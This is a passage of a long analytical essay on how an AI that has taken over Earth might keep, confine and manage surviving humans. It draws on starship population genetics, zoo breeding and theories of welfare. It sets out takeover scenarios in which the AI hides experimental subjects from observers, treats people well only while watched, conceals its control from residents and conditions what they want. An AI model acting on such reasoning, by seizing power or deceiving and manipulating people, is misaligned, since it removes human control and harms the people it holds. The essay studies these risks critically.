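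An experimenter would have to stop people from moving between groups and often from knowing which group they were in. The experimenter would also hold people's health steady or vary it, like any other condition. Some experiments would be pleasant, but they might not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that scientists have occasionally made colonies of extremely happy rats, but once they had learned what happened, they returned to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before drowning.

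A keeper might also want the information without keeping people alive. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued humans as relics might preserve their brains "in amber" or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. They add that aliens might later buy a copy and run the people in it as an "alien zoo".

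The compression argument doesn't rule this out. An AI may learn little from simulating people it has made up, but a detailed scan of a real person contains things the AI didn't put there, so it could learn from running the scan. It could also copy, stop and rerun scanned people, giving it better control groups than any set of villages. If scanned people have experiences, experiments could hurt them as much as anyone else, and the keeper could run a great many experiments.

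### Signalling

A keeper that spares people to make an impression on observers needs to treat them well only in ways those observers can detect and care about. Observers many light years away might detect lit cities and radio broadcasts, but they couldn't easily tell whether people were allowed to leave those cities. The keeper also has no need to continue the good treatment once its audience is gone. Turchin warns that an AI that is benevolent to an observer for practical reasons will stop once the observer loses all control over it.

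Suppose the 40,000 live in a show reserve and a million other people live underground as experimental subjects. Visitors would give the keeper something worth 100 for treating all its humans well, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that they will find the million and give it nothing. The keeper therefore loses 2 on average by hiding the million, so it gives up the experiments only if they are worth less than 2 to it.

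Residents on show might live well, in good health and good houses, with no visible guards. If visitors could talk to them, the keeper would have to make sure they didn't complain. It could give them little to complain about, frighten them, or raise them to be content with whatever they had. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* suggests that humans could serve as ambassadors to aliens and convey the AI's respect for biological life. Ambassadors who had never been able to form a complaint would be poor evidence of good treatment, but only a careful audience would ask how they were raised.

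In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers who such an audience might be. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powers whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, gods or beings who run our world as a simulation. They might care about the welfare or choices of individuals in places they don't control, out of benevolence or because those choices affect how other members of the host behave.

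Bostrom asks what sort of AI humans should build and doesn't discuss kept populations, but his candidates for the host would differ in what they could see. Beings running a simulation might see the million people underground. A civilisation too far away to see anything would have to work out what an AI like the keeper would probably do, so a show reserve would have no effect on it. Bostrom adds that the host may scrutinise how a newcomer reached a decision as well as the decision itself. A keeper that was kind only for the sake of its reputation might fail that test.

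The audience also might not care about humans. Bostrom lists several ways to divide influence over cosmic norms, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy. If votes went by energy, 40,000 powerless people would hardly count. The host might consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea's assumptions about the motives of AIs and aliens need better grounding. A keeper that couldn't tell what its audience wanted would have little reason to provide anything in particular.

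People would do much better if someone who cared about them could check how they lived and reward the AI for treating them well. Matolcsi (2024) proposes such a bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humans build an AI that shares their aims and go on to control much of the universe, they could run many simulations of worlds like ours in which an AI takes over. An AI that had just seized power couldn't tell whether its own world was one of them. If it was, the simulators would be watching and would reward good treatment of humans with planets in the real universe. By treating humans well, an AI that wanted to make paperclips would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated.

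Matolcsi lists what an AI would earn for different ways of treating humans, as a guide to what such payers might want. Leaving people alone and free earns ten planets, minus an amount proportional to how many people the AI kills in the takeover. Permanently leaving some population alive and free earns two. The AI also earns two if it kills everyone but runs their scanned brains in a virtual world, as long as superintelligent advisers confirm that the copies have experiences like those of physical people. Improvements to Earth can earn ten more if Matolcsi would approve of them and the inhabitants don't really disapprove.

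On these terms the keeper would lose by restricting people, because their freedom is part of what it is rewarded for. Those rewarding it can also look underground. The AI must rewrite its code so that it will never harm people, and must do so before it is clever enough to work out whether anyone is watching. It would then keep behaving well even if it later found that nobody was watching, which answers Turchin's worry.

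An AI that didn't mind how it kept people alive would probably keep them only as software, because that would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving Earth would take perhaps a thousand times as much.

Even under Matolcsi's bargain, the keeper would prevent people from building a rival AI and would step in, as little as possible, if another technology might wipe them out. The payers would also decide what counted as an improvement, and Matolcsi would largely defer to what people in 2024 would have approved of. If inhabitants later wanted something that would have shocked the people of 2024, they would have to arrange it themselves.

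The table compares what a keeper would want if it had only one purpose. "Open" means the purpose gives the keeper no clear reason to interfere either way.

| | Backup | Watching | Experiments | Show | Verified payment on Matolcsi's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Good, even without the keeper's clinics | Whatever it would have been without help | Good or bad, as the experiment demands | Good where visible | No harm; the keeper can earn more by improving it |
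| Skills | Farming, medicine, repair and improvisation | Whatever people develop | Open, unless under study | Open, unless the audience asks | For the people to decide |
| Variety of cultures | Useful, in case one group fails | Wanted, without outside influence | Some groups alike, others made to differ | Open; one presentable culture may do | For the people to decide |
| Knowledge of their situation | Technical knowledge needed; political knowledge risky | Withheld if it would change behaviour | Often withheld | Embarrassing facts withheld | Open |
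| Freedom of movement | Free at work; little travel between settlements | Unrestricted where people know nothing of the keeper | Restricted | Enough to look free | Free on Earth |
| Contact with the keeper | Useful for training, but people must manage without it | None that people notice | As the experiment demands | Staged, if visitors expect it | As little as will prevent catastrophe |

### When the purposes mix

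A keeper with several purposes would in some ways be safer for people than a keeper with one, but it would also restrict them more. If its backup workers were also on display, it would have to keep them both competent and presentable. A keeper that wanted only a backup might not mind if people knew their history, but if it also wanted to observe an ordinary human society, it would have to hide the takeover from them. It might bring people up to maintain its machines while believing they were looking after an old human power grid.

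Some purposes conflict too much for the same people to serve them all. People trained for years to repair the keeper's computers could not also serve as an undisturbed society, and starving them for an experiment would make them useless as a backup. The easiest solution would be to divide people up, with mechanics in one place, an isolated society in another and experimental subjects somewhere visitors never went. The needs of one purpose would then no longer limit how people were treated for another, and how well people lived would vary enormously between groups. An audience that could inspect every group and would reward the keeper only if all of them lived well could prevent this, and would protect people better than any number of vague reasons to find them useful.

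### Independent judgement

One use does seem to need people with free minds. A keeper might want somebody to tell it when it was wrong.

Turchin comes close to this in advice to a young AI. The AI's goals may not be the ones its makers meant to give it, and only the makers know what they meant. If it kills them, it will never find out, and if it tries to change their minds, it may damage their understanding of its correct goals. Turchin concludes that it should work on extending their lives. The makers' grandchildren would know only secondhand what the makers had intended.

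The same reasoning applies to any question on which a keeper wants an opinion other than its own. People who told the keeper only what it hoped to hear would be no help. To be worth consulting, they would need accurate information, including about the keeper, and they would have to be able to disagree with it without fear. They would also need to differ among themselves, because people who had all learned to think the same way would make the same mistakes. Of the uses considered here, consulting people gives a keeper the best reason to tell them the truth and not to engineer their contentment.

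An AI that kept people for their independent views could still leave them with little power. It could listen to its critics and ignore them. It might need only a few hundred and could leave everyone else ignorant. It might want their views on physics but not on their confinement. An AI with no doubts about its goals, or no interest in what its makers had meant, would not have Turchin's reason to keep people at all, and Turchin concedes that most arguments of this sort are weak. A superintelligence might also learn to predict what free people would say, though it would need some free people to learn from, perhaps only for a short time.

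### Would an undecided keeper leave people free?

An AI that keeps humans in reserve doesn't yet know what it will use them for. This uncertainty may be what protects the humans best, because the AI might one day need resourceful mechanics, an undisturbed culture or independent critics, and some of these would be hard to recover once lost. For example, it can't easily restore the habit of self-government to people whose families have taken orders for ten generations. Turchin advises an AI to avoid irreversible changes, which would include killing people, breeding them to be docile or merging all their cultures into one.

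The keeper can have reason to leave people free even if it will probably never need them. Suppose it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will one day need people who have always governed themselves, and that having them would then be worth 5,000 to it. Keeping such people is worth 5 to it now. If it expects to lose less than 5 by letting them govern themselves, including the risk, it should let them.

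But this is a reason to have some self-governing people, and one free town among twenty docile ones might be enough. The keeper might not need even that town. Turchin estimates that the information about humans would fit into several milligrams of computing material. If a keeper could restart a free society from scans, it could store the scans instead of keeping living people.

Variety and freedom can also conflict. A keeper that wanted the widest range of human societies would preserve harsh and secretive ones along with free ones. Free people copy their neighbours, marry outsiders and leave places they dislike, which makes societies more alike. To preserve variety, the keeper might have to stop a girl from leaving a sect that treated her badly if it were the only sect of its kind.

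The keeper would also be protecting its own options rather than the residents'. It would want to remain able to put them to work, move them or experiment on them, so it couldn't let them become strong enough to refuse. It also wouldn't stay undecided for ever. One reader replied to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* in the voice of an uncaring AI, which promised to keep humans "in some form" until it knew they weren't helpful, and warned them not to expect its uncertainty to save them for long. A successor would probably be least certain just after taking power, which is also when free people could do it the most harm.

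## How many people would be kept, and how far they could change

The figure of 40,000 residents in the reserve comes from work on starship populations. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, by the anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014), estimates how many people would have to leave Earth for their descendants to be healthy after about 150 years in space. A keeper that wanted no more people than it needed would face much the same problem, since nobody new can join a starship or a sealed reserve.

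### The smallest population that lasts

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population likely to survive a stated time in good genetic and demographic health. The stated time matters, because ten healthy adults would probably last a decade but not a thousand years. Small populations can die out by chance if one generation has too few girls or too few people of similar age. They can also die out through inbreeding, because when people have to have children with relatives, those children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant.

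Smith estimated that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be needed, with 40,000 as a safe figure. Of those 40,000 people, 23,400 would be able to have children and the rest would be too young or too old. He allowed for at least one severe catastrophe on the way, and thought earlier proposals of a few hundred people were much too low.

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated 6,300-year voyages on a ship with room for 500 people and found that a starting crew of 98 was enough. Each year, the program counts everyone aboard. If there are fewer than 450 people, it lets women have three children each on average. Otherwise, nobody may conceive, although women who are already pregnant may give birth. People may conceive only between the ages of 32 and 40, and never with anyone the program counts as a relative. The program pairs men and women at random, without lasting couples.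 About half the voyages that started with 25 women and 25 men ended in extinction, while all those that started with 98 people succeeded.

These rules mattered more for survival than the size of the crew did. When Marin and Beluffi also simulated a fixed average of two children per woman, with births allowed only from ages 35 to 40, a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. Adjusting the number of children every year saved a crew of 150 only once the simulation also allowed births at younger ages.

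Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants. They add that a real crew would need to be larger to allow for factors such as people's sexual preferences.

*World ships* (2020), a later review, explains why the estimates are so far apart. Smith expected a disaster sooner or later and assumed that people on a ship would have nowhere to flee. Marin and Beluffi sought the minimum, since every extra person adds mass to the ship. The review considers Smith's highest figures too high and reduces an earlier design of eight villages with 5,000 people each to eight villages of 500 to 1,000, or about 4,000 people in all. On that estimate, the reserve is ten times as big as it needs to be.

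The smaller the population, the more closely somebody has to control its births. Among 98 people, one couple's decision to stay childless or to marry within the family could matter to everyone. Among 40,000, the keeper could let people marry whom they liked and watch only the total. *World ships* expects travellers to make their own rules about family size, as many societies have done, and a keeper could leave this to its residents too. But it could hardly do so with 98 people unless they all agreed to let a pedigree choose their partners. (Such control is also a loss of freedom, whoever benefits from it.)

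### What drift takes away

Even a population in no danger of dying out loses genetic variety. Parents pass on only half their genes to each child, so by chance some variants reach nobody in the next generation, and in a closed population no newcomer brings them back. Geneticists call this *drift*. The share of the original diversity that remains after *t* generations is

(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*.

Diversity here means the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, differ. *N*ₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population, with random mating and steady numbers, that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the head count, because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average *N*ₑ of about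 a tenth of the head count across 102 species. Smith assumed an *N*ₑ of well over half the head count for his starship.

If *N*ₑ is 50, each generation keeps 99% of the diversity of the one before. After 100 generations, or nearly 3,000 years, about 37% (0.99^100) is left. An *N*ₑ of 500 leaves 90%, and Smith's 23,400 leaves 99.8%.

Conservation biologists have long used 50 as a rule of thumb for avoiding harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 for keeping enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, notes that some researchers now want to double both numbers while others think the old ones are enough. Even the doubled figures are far below 23,400, so a keeper concerned only with genetic drift could manage with a much smaller reserve.

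It could also slow drift by making people wait to have children. Suppose the 450 people on Marin and Beluffi's ship have an effective size of 250. If they have children at 36 on average, about 175 generations pass in 6,300 years and 70% of the diversity remains, compared with 252 generations and 60% if they have them at 25.

The formula gives little information about rare variants, which a keeper studying humans might want most. If one person in a million carries a particular variant, about 8,000 people alive today have it. But there is a 96% chance that a random group of 40,000 people would include none of them.

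### From eight billion to 40,000

A keeper could reduce the human population from today's eight billion to 40,000 by killing or sterilising most people, or by limiting couples to one child.

Killing would be the quickest way to reduce the population. In a city of a million, five people would survive. Having lost nearly everyone they knew, they would be unlikely to want the keeper restored, as a backup would need to. A keeper that hoped to impress observers would also have to hide the killing.

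The keeper could reduce the population without killing anyone by choosing enough people to found the reserve, sterilising the rest and waiting about a century for them to die. Billions of people who wanted children would never have any. Most schools would close within twenty years, and the last of the sterilised would grow old with almost no young people outside the reserve. By then the keeper might have little reason to look after them, since it had already decided that it didn't need them or their children.

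If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Shrinking from eight billion people to 40,000 would take nearly 18 generations, or some 500 years. Everyone alive today could live out a normal life, and most of those who wanted a child could have one. But none of those children would have a brother or sister, and their own children would have no aunts, uncles or cousins. Each generation would also have to support an elderly generation twice its size, unless the keeper's machines did the work.

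The keeper's patience would affect which method it chose. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, land it gets in 500 years is worth less than 1% of land it gets today, so it would lose nearly all the land's value by waiting for families to shrink. With a factor of 0.999, the later land is worth 61% as much, and by waiting the keeper might avoid a war. These figures leave out the people who would never be born, who may be the greatest loss.

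### Births and surplus animals

Once the reserve has 40,000 people, the keeper has to match births to deaths. If people live for 80 years on average, there is room for 500 births a year. If the keeper's medicine lets them live for 400 years, there is room for only 100, and children under 18 make up less than 5% of the population instead of more than 20%.

Zoos already have this problem. *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 1970 to 2023 for 774 mammal populations in North America and Europe. Better care has helped the animals live longer, which leaves less room for newborns, so many zoos limit breeding with hormonal contraception, castration or separate enclosures for males and females. As a result, the populations have grown older and have fewer breeding animals, which makes it harder for them to recover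 from an epidemic or a few bad years.

Zoo populations may be doing better than this suggests. *Expected demographic and genetic declines not found*, an analysis of more than 400 zoo and aquarium populations over nearly 20 years, found no demographic or genetic change in most of them. But the two analyses used different measures and periods, and a population can remain stable for 20 years while it runs short of young animals.

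Meireles and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for or closely with zoos, want zoos to let more animals breed. If a zoo has no room for the surplus animals and nowhere to send them, they recommend "controlled mortality", which means humanely killing some of them.

In July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed twelve of its 43 Guinea baboons. Their enclosure was designed for 25, and they were injuring one another more often than baboons do in the wild. According to the zoo's *Baboon Population Management*, other zoos had taken only 16 baboons since 2011, and there was nowhere safe to release the rest. Contraception had left females permanently infertile, and the zoo ruled out sterilising them all because European zoos want a reserve population of the species. Staff chose which animals to kill partly by age, sex and fitness, and spared pregnant and nursing females. They gave samples to researchers and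 fed the meat to lions and tigers. Animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint (Shelton, 2025, *Outcry in Germany as zoo kills 12 baboons*).

The zoo keeps these baboons for a purpose quite like the one AI successors might have for keeping humans. It wants a reserve in case the wild population fails, so it can't let them stop breeding, but it doesn't have space for every animal they produce. Browning, a philosopher who has written on the killing of zoo animals, thinks even the most carefully managed breeding programme will produce some surplus. Animals too old to breed are one common source of surplus, and by the same reasoning, people too old to have children would be surplus in a human reserve.

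A superintelligence would have better options than Nuremberg Zoo did. It could presumably develop reliable, reversible contraception and build another village more easily than a zoo can build another enclosure. So it probably wouldn't need to kill anyone to control the population's size. It might still withhold treatments for ageing, so that a backup population always had enough young people to train.

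Zoos also choose which animals mate. *Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations* found that choosing the breeders least related to the rest of the population led to less inbreeding than random mating. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* describes another way to preserve diversity, which is to lengthen the generations by removing the offspring of early pairings. Applied to people, the first method would mean arranged marriages and the second would mean taking children away from young mothers. Either method might benefit a keeper with 98 people, but would have almost no benefit for one with 40,000.

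### Stopping the clock

A keeper might also want to control what people invent and how their culture changes, partly because people who develop new technology might eventually build a rival AI or a weapon it hadn't foreseen. The keeper could examine each invention as it appeared, but banning invention would be less trouble if it had no use for people's new ideas.

A keeper that studies people may have another reason to limit how much they change. If it wants to know what humans were like before AI took over, residents who have changed a great deal since then are worse evidence. Similarly, *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* describes conservation programmes as trying to "halt evolution" so that captive animals remain representative of wild ones.

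A keeper that watched humanity as a source of new patterns wouldn't want to freeze human technology, because it would learn more if people kept inventing things. A keeper that preserved people as a backup would have to choose carefully which level of technology to allow. People restricted to the technology of 1800 would be easy to control but couldn't repair a computer, while people with the technology of 2026 could repair one but might also know how to build an AI.

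Technology would be easier to freeze than culture, because the keeper could confiscate machines and prevent people from making new ones. Culture changes whenever children speak or dress a little differently from their parents. To stop a language from changing, the keeper would have to correct every child who picked up a new pronunciation, or arrange for parents to do it. People who grew up under that much correction would no longer reliably represent people who grew up without it.

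### Why people would change anyway

The residents' genes would change too. In *Human Universals and Cultural Evolution on Interstellar Voyages* (2014), Smith regards it as certain that the human genome will go on evolving on a voyage lasting several generations, as it does on Earth. Drift and selection both contribute. In captivity, selection favours traits that help an animal breed there, which may not help it elsewhere.

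*Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (Frankham, 2007) reviews the evidence for such adaptation in other species. After 25 generations in captivity, one population of wild rats had become more docile, began breeding 55% earlier and had almost three times as many litters. Such changes are overwhelmingly harmful once animals return to the wild. Hatchery fish, for instance, had only 5 to 15% of the lifetime breeding success of wild fish. Frankham attributes most of the adaptation to gene variants that are useful in captivity but rare in the wild because they are harmful there. For example, one variant that spread among captive screwworm flies made them worse at flying.

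Frankham uses the drift formula again in an equation to predict how far a captive population will adapt. Selection produces a little less change in each generation than in the one before, because drift removes some of the variety that selection works on. With an effective size of 25, the total change after 50 generations is about 32 times the first generation's change. With an effective size of 500, it is about 49 times. A larger population therefore adapts further to captivity, although it is safer from inbreeding.

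Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues (2002), in *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, saw both effects in fruit flies. They kept 23 populations in comfortable conditions for 50 generations, with effective sizes from 25 to 500. There, the small populations bred less well because of inbreeding, and some of the large ones bred better. When the researchers moved the flies to harsher conditions meant to resemble the wild, breeding success was 64 to 86% lower than in control flies, and the largest and smallest populations did worst.

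Fifty human generations take about 1,400 years. If people changed as the flies did, a population that a keeper had looked after for that long might be badly suited to the emergency it was kept for.

Zoo animals seem to be adapting as well. *Contemporary genetic adaptation in zoos and conservation breeding programs* assessed 31 vertebrate populations and found widespread adaptive genetic change, at rates comparable to those in the wild. Nobody yet knows how much this matters for animals that return to the wild. *Evolution in Zoos and Conservation Breeding Programs*, from African Lion Safari, a wildlife park that took part in the research, notes that researchers who found such change would still have to learn which traits were changing.

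People might evolve less than flies because they cope with harsh conditions largely through skills and tools, which they can teach their children, and because good medicine would let nearly everyone survive long enough to have a family. But a keeper that controlled births would be selecting people, even if it didn't mean to. If it allowed births only between the ages of 32 and 40, as on Marin and Beluffi's ship, women whose fertility ended early would have fewer children, and later generations would probably stay fertile longer. If it gave permission to have children as a reward for good service, as A. Nobody's caretaker essay suggests, it would be breeding for obedience to the extent that obedience is heritable. *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* treats adaptation to an artificial environment under human selection as domestication.

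The keeper could resist these changes. Woodworth and colleagues suggest splitting a captive population into separate groups, and Frankham adds that crossing separate captive populations reduces the harm when animals return to the wild. A keeper with several isolated villages could do the same by letting people move between them every few centuries. It could also store eggs and sperm from the first residents and use them in every later generation. That would almost stop genetic change, but every child in the reserve would have genetic parents who had died long before.

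### Would a keeper want millions?

These estimates are all for the fewest people a keeper could manage with. It might prefer to keep many more, since people take up little room. *World ships* cites a calculation by Marin and colleagues that 0.45 square kilometres of artificial farmland could feed 500 people a varied diet, with most of the crops grown in mist instead of soil. At that rate, 40,000 people would need 36 square kilometres, and a million would need 900, about the area of Berlin. Eight billion would need 7.2 million square kilometres, somewhat less than the area of Australia. These figures leave out housing and land for generating power, but they suggest that a successor with all of Earth wouldn't have to reduce humanity to 40,000 to feed it.

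Keeping more people would also make a better backup. In one of Smith's simulations, which *World ships* reproduces, several separate villages begin with 1,000 people each. A random catastrophe leaves one village with so few people of the right age and sex that the survivors struggle to find partners, and it dies out while the others continue. If each village independently had a 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing them all would be 1 in 10,000 with four villages and 1 in 100 million with eight.

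But this is a better reason to keep dozens of villages than thousands. After the first eight or so, nearly all the remaining danger comes from disasters that would hit every village at once, and adding more villages of the same kind does little to reduce it. So a keeper that cared only about survival might stop at tens of thousands of people.

The argument for millions is stronger if the backup has to do more than survive. In *World ships*, villagers would make most of what they need at home, as early farmers did. They could feed themselves after the keeper's machines failed, but they couldn't make a microchip. Making one from raw materials takes a huge number of specialists, and other people to train and feed them. Nobody knows how many people that is, but it is surely far more than 4,000. The keeper could keep fewer people if it stored spare parts and instructions that survived whatever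 destroyed its machines.

A keeper that wanted information might also need many people. About 7,000 languages are spoken today, and keeping a village of 1,000 speakers for each would take seven million people. Preserving rare gene variants and running experiments with control groups would take more. A keeper that wanted to show humans to an audience might need only a few thousand, unless the audience cared how many there had been before.

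So a keeper might well preserve millions of people. An undecided keeper would also have a reason to leave the population alone for a while, since a reduced population would take centuries to grow back. Backup, information and signalling are much weaker reasons to keep all eight billion. Whether all of them survived would depend on whether reducing their number was worth the effort.

Millions of people would also need much less supervision than a few hundred. With ten million, the keeper could ignore who married whom and would lose almost no genetic diversity to drift. It would still have to monitor the population's size, because ten million people growing by 1% a year would reach eight billion in about 670 years.

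## How good a life such people could have

People could live very well in a population of only a few thousand, or be miserable in one of ten million where they marry whom they like. Suppose three reserves have the same population, equally plentiful food and medicine, and equally little violence, and differ only in what their residents know and want.

In the fenced reserve, people know that a keeper confines them, and some of them mind. In the conditioned reserve, people also know this, but the keeper has brought them up to want nothing that the reserve doesn't have. In the hidden reserve, nobody has heard of the keeper. People think they live in an ordinary country and that the storms that turn back every ship that sails too far are natural.

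### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. *Hedonism* holds that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. *Desire theories* hold that it is getting what one wants. *Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

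In Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. In the encyclopedia's test case, you can have eighty fulfilling years as a human or live as a barely conscious oyster that feels a faint pleasure for as long as you like. If Bentham was right, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one, which many people refuse to accept.

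A keeper with good enough medicine could offer something similar. A resident who gets 3 units of pleasure a year for 400 years gets 1,200 in total, while a free person who gets 8 units a year for 80 years gets 640. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are by their nature more valuable than any amount of simpler ones. Critics have long answered that this extra value must come from something other than pleasantness, and that Mill had therefore given up hedonism.

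Desire theories differ over which desires count. The simplest version adds up all the satisfied ones, but Derek Parfit found a problem with this. Suppose a free, highly addictive drug gave no pleasure but caused a strong desire for more every morning, and quite severe suffering if you went without. Taking it would give you thousands of satisfied desires, yet you would have no good reason to start. A keeper could produce satisfied desires in the same way, by bringing people up with a strong daily wish for something it can always supply, such as the sound of a bell at dawn.

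Other versions give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires a person would still have if fully informed. The encyclopedia supports the second idea with the case of an orphan who began training as a monk very young. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, but he stays in the monastery because he has no idea what those lives would be like, although one of them might have been better for him. People in the hidden reserve know even less than the orphan, and nobody offers them a choice.

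Here is how each reserve does on each theory:

| | Fenced | Conditioned | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good, except for people whom the fence makes unhappy | As good as it feels | As good as it feels |
| Desires people have now | Some strong desires go unsatisfied | People get nearly everything they want | Desires about the wider world fail without anyone noticing |
| Informed desires | Much the same, as far as people know their situation | Depends on whether the conditioning would survive the facts | Hard to say, because the facts would change what people want |
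| Objective list | Friendship and family, but limited knowledge | The same, with less control over one's own aims | Friendship and family, but a false picture of the world |

The hidden reserve is a hard case for an informed-desire theory because the theory should count only desires a person actually has. If learning the truth would make a woman want to leave, leaving still wouldn't benefit her now, because she doesn't yet want to. Someone who says it would benefit her anyway is relying on an objective-list theory instead.

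### Is anything missing if they are happy?

A defender of the conditioned reserve might argue like this:

1. How well a life goes depends only on how happy it is.
2. The residents are as happy as they could be.
3. So nothing that would make their lives better is missing.

Step 2 claims that the residents are more than content. In the caretaker essay, A. Nobody compares their world to a Garden of Eden in which the AI removes temptation instead of forbidding anything. The residents would feel they were living in a golden age and never notice that they lacked anything. But people can be content without being very happy. A keeper wants its people to give no trouble, and lowering their hopes may be an easier way to achieve this than giving them more pleasure. A resident who has never heard an orchestra doesn't miss it, but she might have loved it. So even a hedonist could think her life lacked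 a lot.

A keeper could still make its residents as happy as possible, perhaps with drugs, and then the argument would depend on step 1. The best-known objection to this step is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not remember plugging in. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, which would suggest they care about more than how their lives feel.

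Most people do refuse to plug in. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84% chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment excludes, such as the machine breaking down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, a moral reason that doesn't show they themselves would be worse off in the machine.

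People may also prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% would if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. Only 24 people answered the prison version. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain why people refuse to enter the machine, and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

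Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Just over half of respondents thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concluded that this fairer test gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

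Rowland noticed that Boris would have far more fun in the machine. People might value reality and still think enough pleasure outweighs it. In Rowland's version, the two lives are equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replies that participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who saw no difference should also have split about evenly between the two answers. But a forced choice shows how many people prefer reality, not how strongly they prefer it. Somebody who would give up one pleasant afternoon for reality counts the same as somebody who would give up ten years.

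So step 1 is doubtful but not refuted. Most people seem to give reality some weight, and many would trade it for enough pleasure.

The reserves also differ from the experience machine in important ways. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The conditioned reserve is closer to the pill, since its residents see their surroundings correctly and feel better about them than they otherwise would.

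The hidden reserve is more like Shelly Kagan's case of a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think that his life went worse than if the love had been real. In the hidden reserve, though, a woman's husband really does love her. He knows no more about the keeper than she does, and he married her because he wanted to. Although she is wrong about who controls her country, she is right about nearly everyone she knows.

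A resident of the reserve who was told the truth and was free to leave might still stay. Basil Smith has argued that people may refuse to leave the experience machine because they want to keep their relationships, and *Experience machine experiments* notes that this could be a rational choice rather than a bias. A resident who could only leave without the people she knew would have the same reason to stay, so we could learn little from her choice about how good the reserve was.

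### Wants that fit the fence

A defender of the conditioned reserve could also drop the claim about happiness and say that its people do well because they have everything they want. Jon Elster's chapter *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, explains why having everything they want may not be enough. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it believes it can't have them, so its opinion is a poor reason to withhold them. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, a preference shaped by the lack of better options.

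People can also want something because they can't have it. Elster describes a person who prefers London while living in Paris, and Paris while living in London. Some people in the fenced reserve may long for the world outside because they can't go there, and might stop longing for it if the gate were opened. So neither longing nor contentment is conclusive evidence of whether they are deprived.

Elster suggests a way to tell learning from adjustment, using the example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to a city. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer the city. If he still prefers it after going back to the farm, he has probably learned something about the two lives. If he soon prefers the farm again, he has just adjusted to his surroundings.

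We could test a woman from the conditioned reserve in the same way, by letting her spend five years outside and then return. If she went on missing the outside world, her old contentment would look like ignorance. The test isn't perfect, since addiction can also cause a lasting change. She would also have to be able to come back, and the keeper might not want her to tell her neighbours what she had seen.

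Conditioning is more troubling than sour grapes because someone else deliberately shapes what a person wants. A keeper that controls both what people want and what they get can make the two match by changing whichever is easier.

Nussbaum gives real examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water and electricity, and they were happy with the changes and would not have gone back. Another woman, Jayamma, did heavier work at a brick kiln than the men did, for less pay. She didn't complain, because she thought this was how things were and would be.

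Nussbaum concludes that if we treat everyone's existing preferences as equally good guides, we can't criticise an unjust arrangement that people have accepted. But she also rejects ignoring what people want, which would dismiss what Jayamma has learned from experience.

The examples only partly fit a keeper's reserve. Malnutrition harms people on any theory of welfare, and nobody in the conditioned reserve is malnourished. But the examples still show that people can lack something important without feeling the lack. The Indian women could also act on their new discontent. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife reflects that total neglect may hurt less than an injustice one notices but can't change. If the people of the hidden reserve learned the truth and could do nothing about it, they might only become unhappy.

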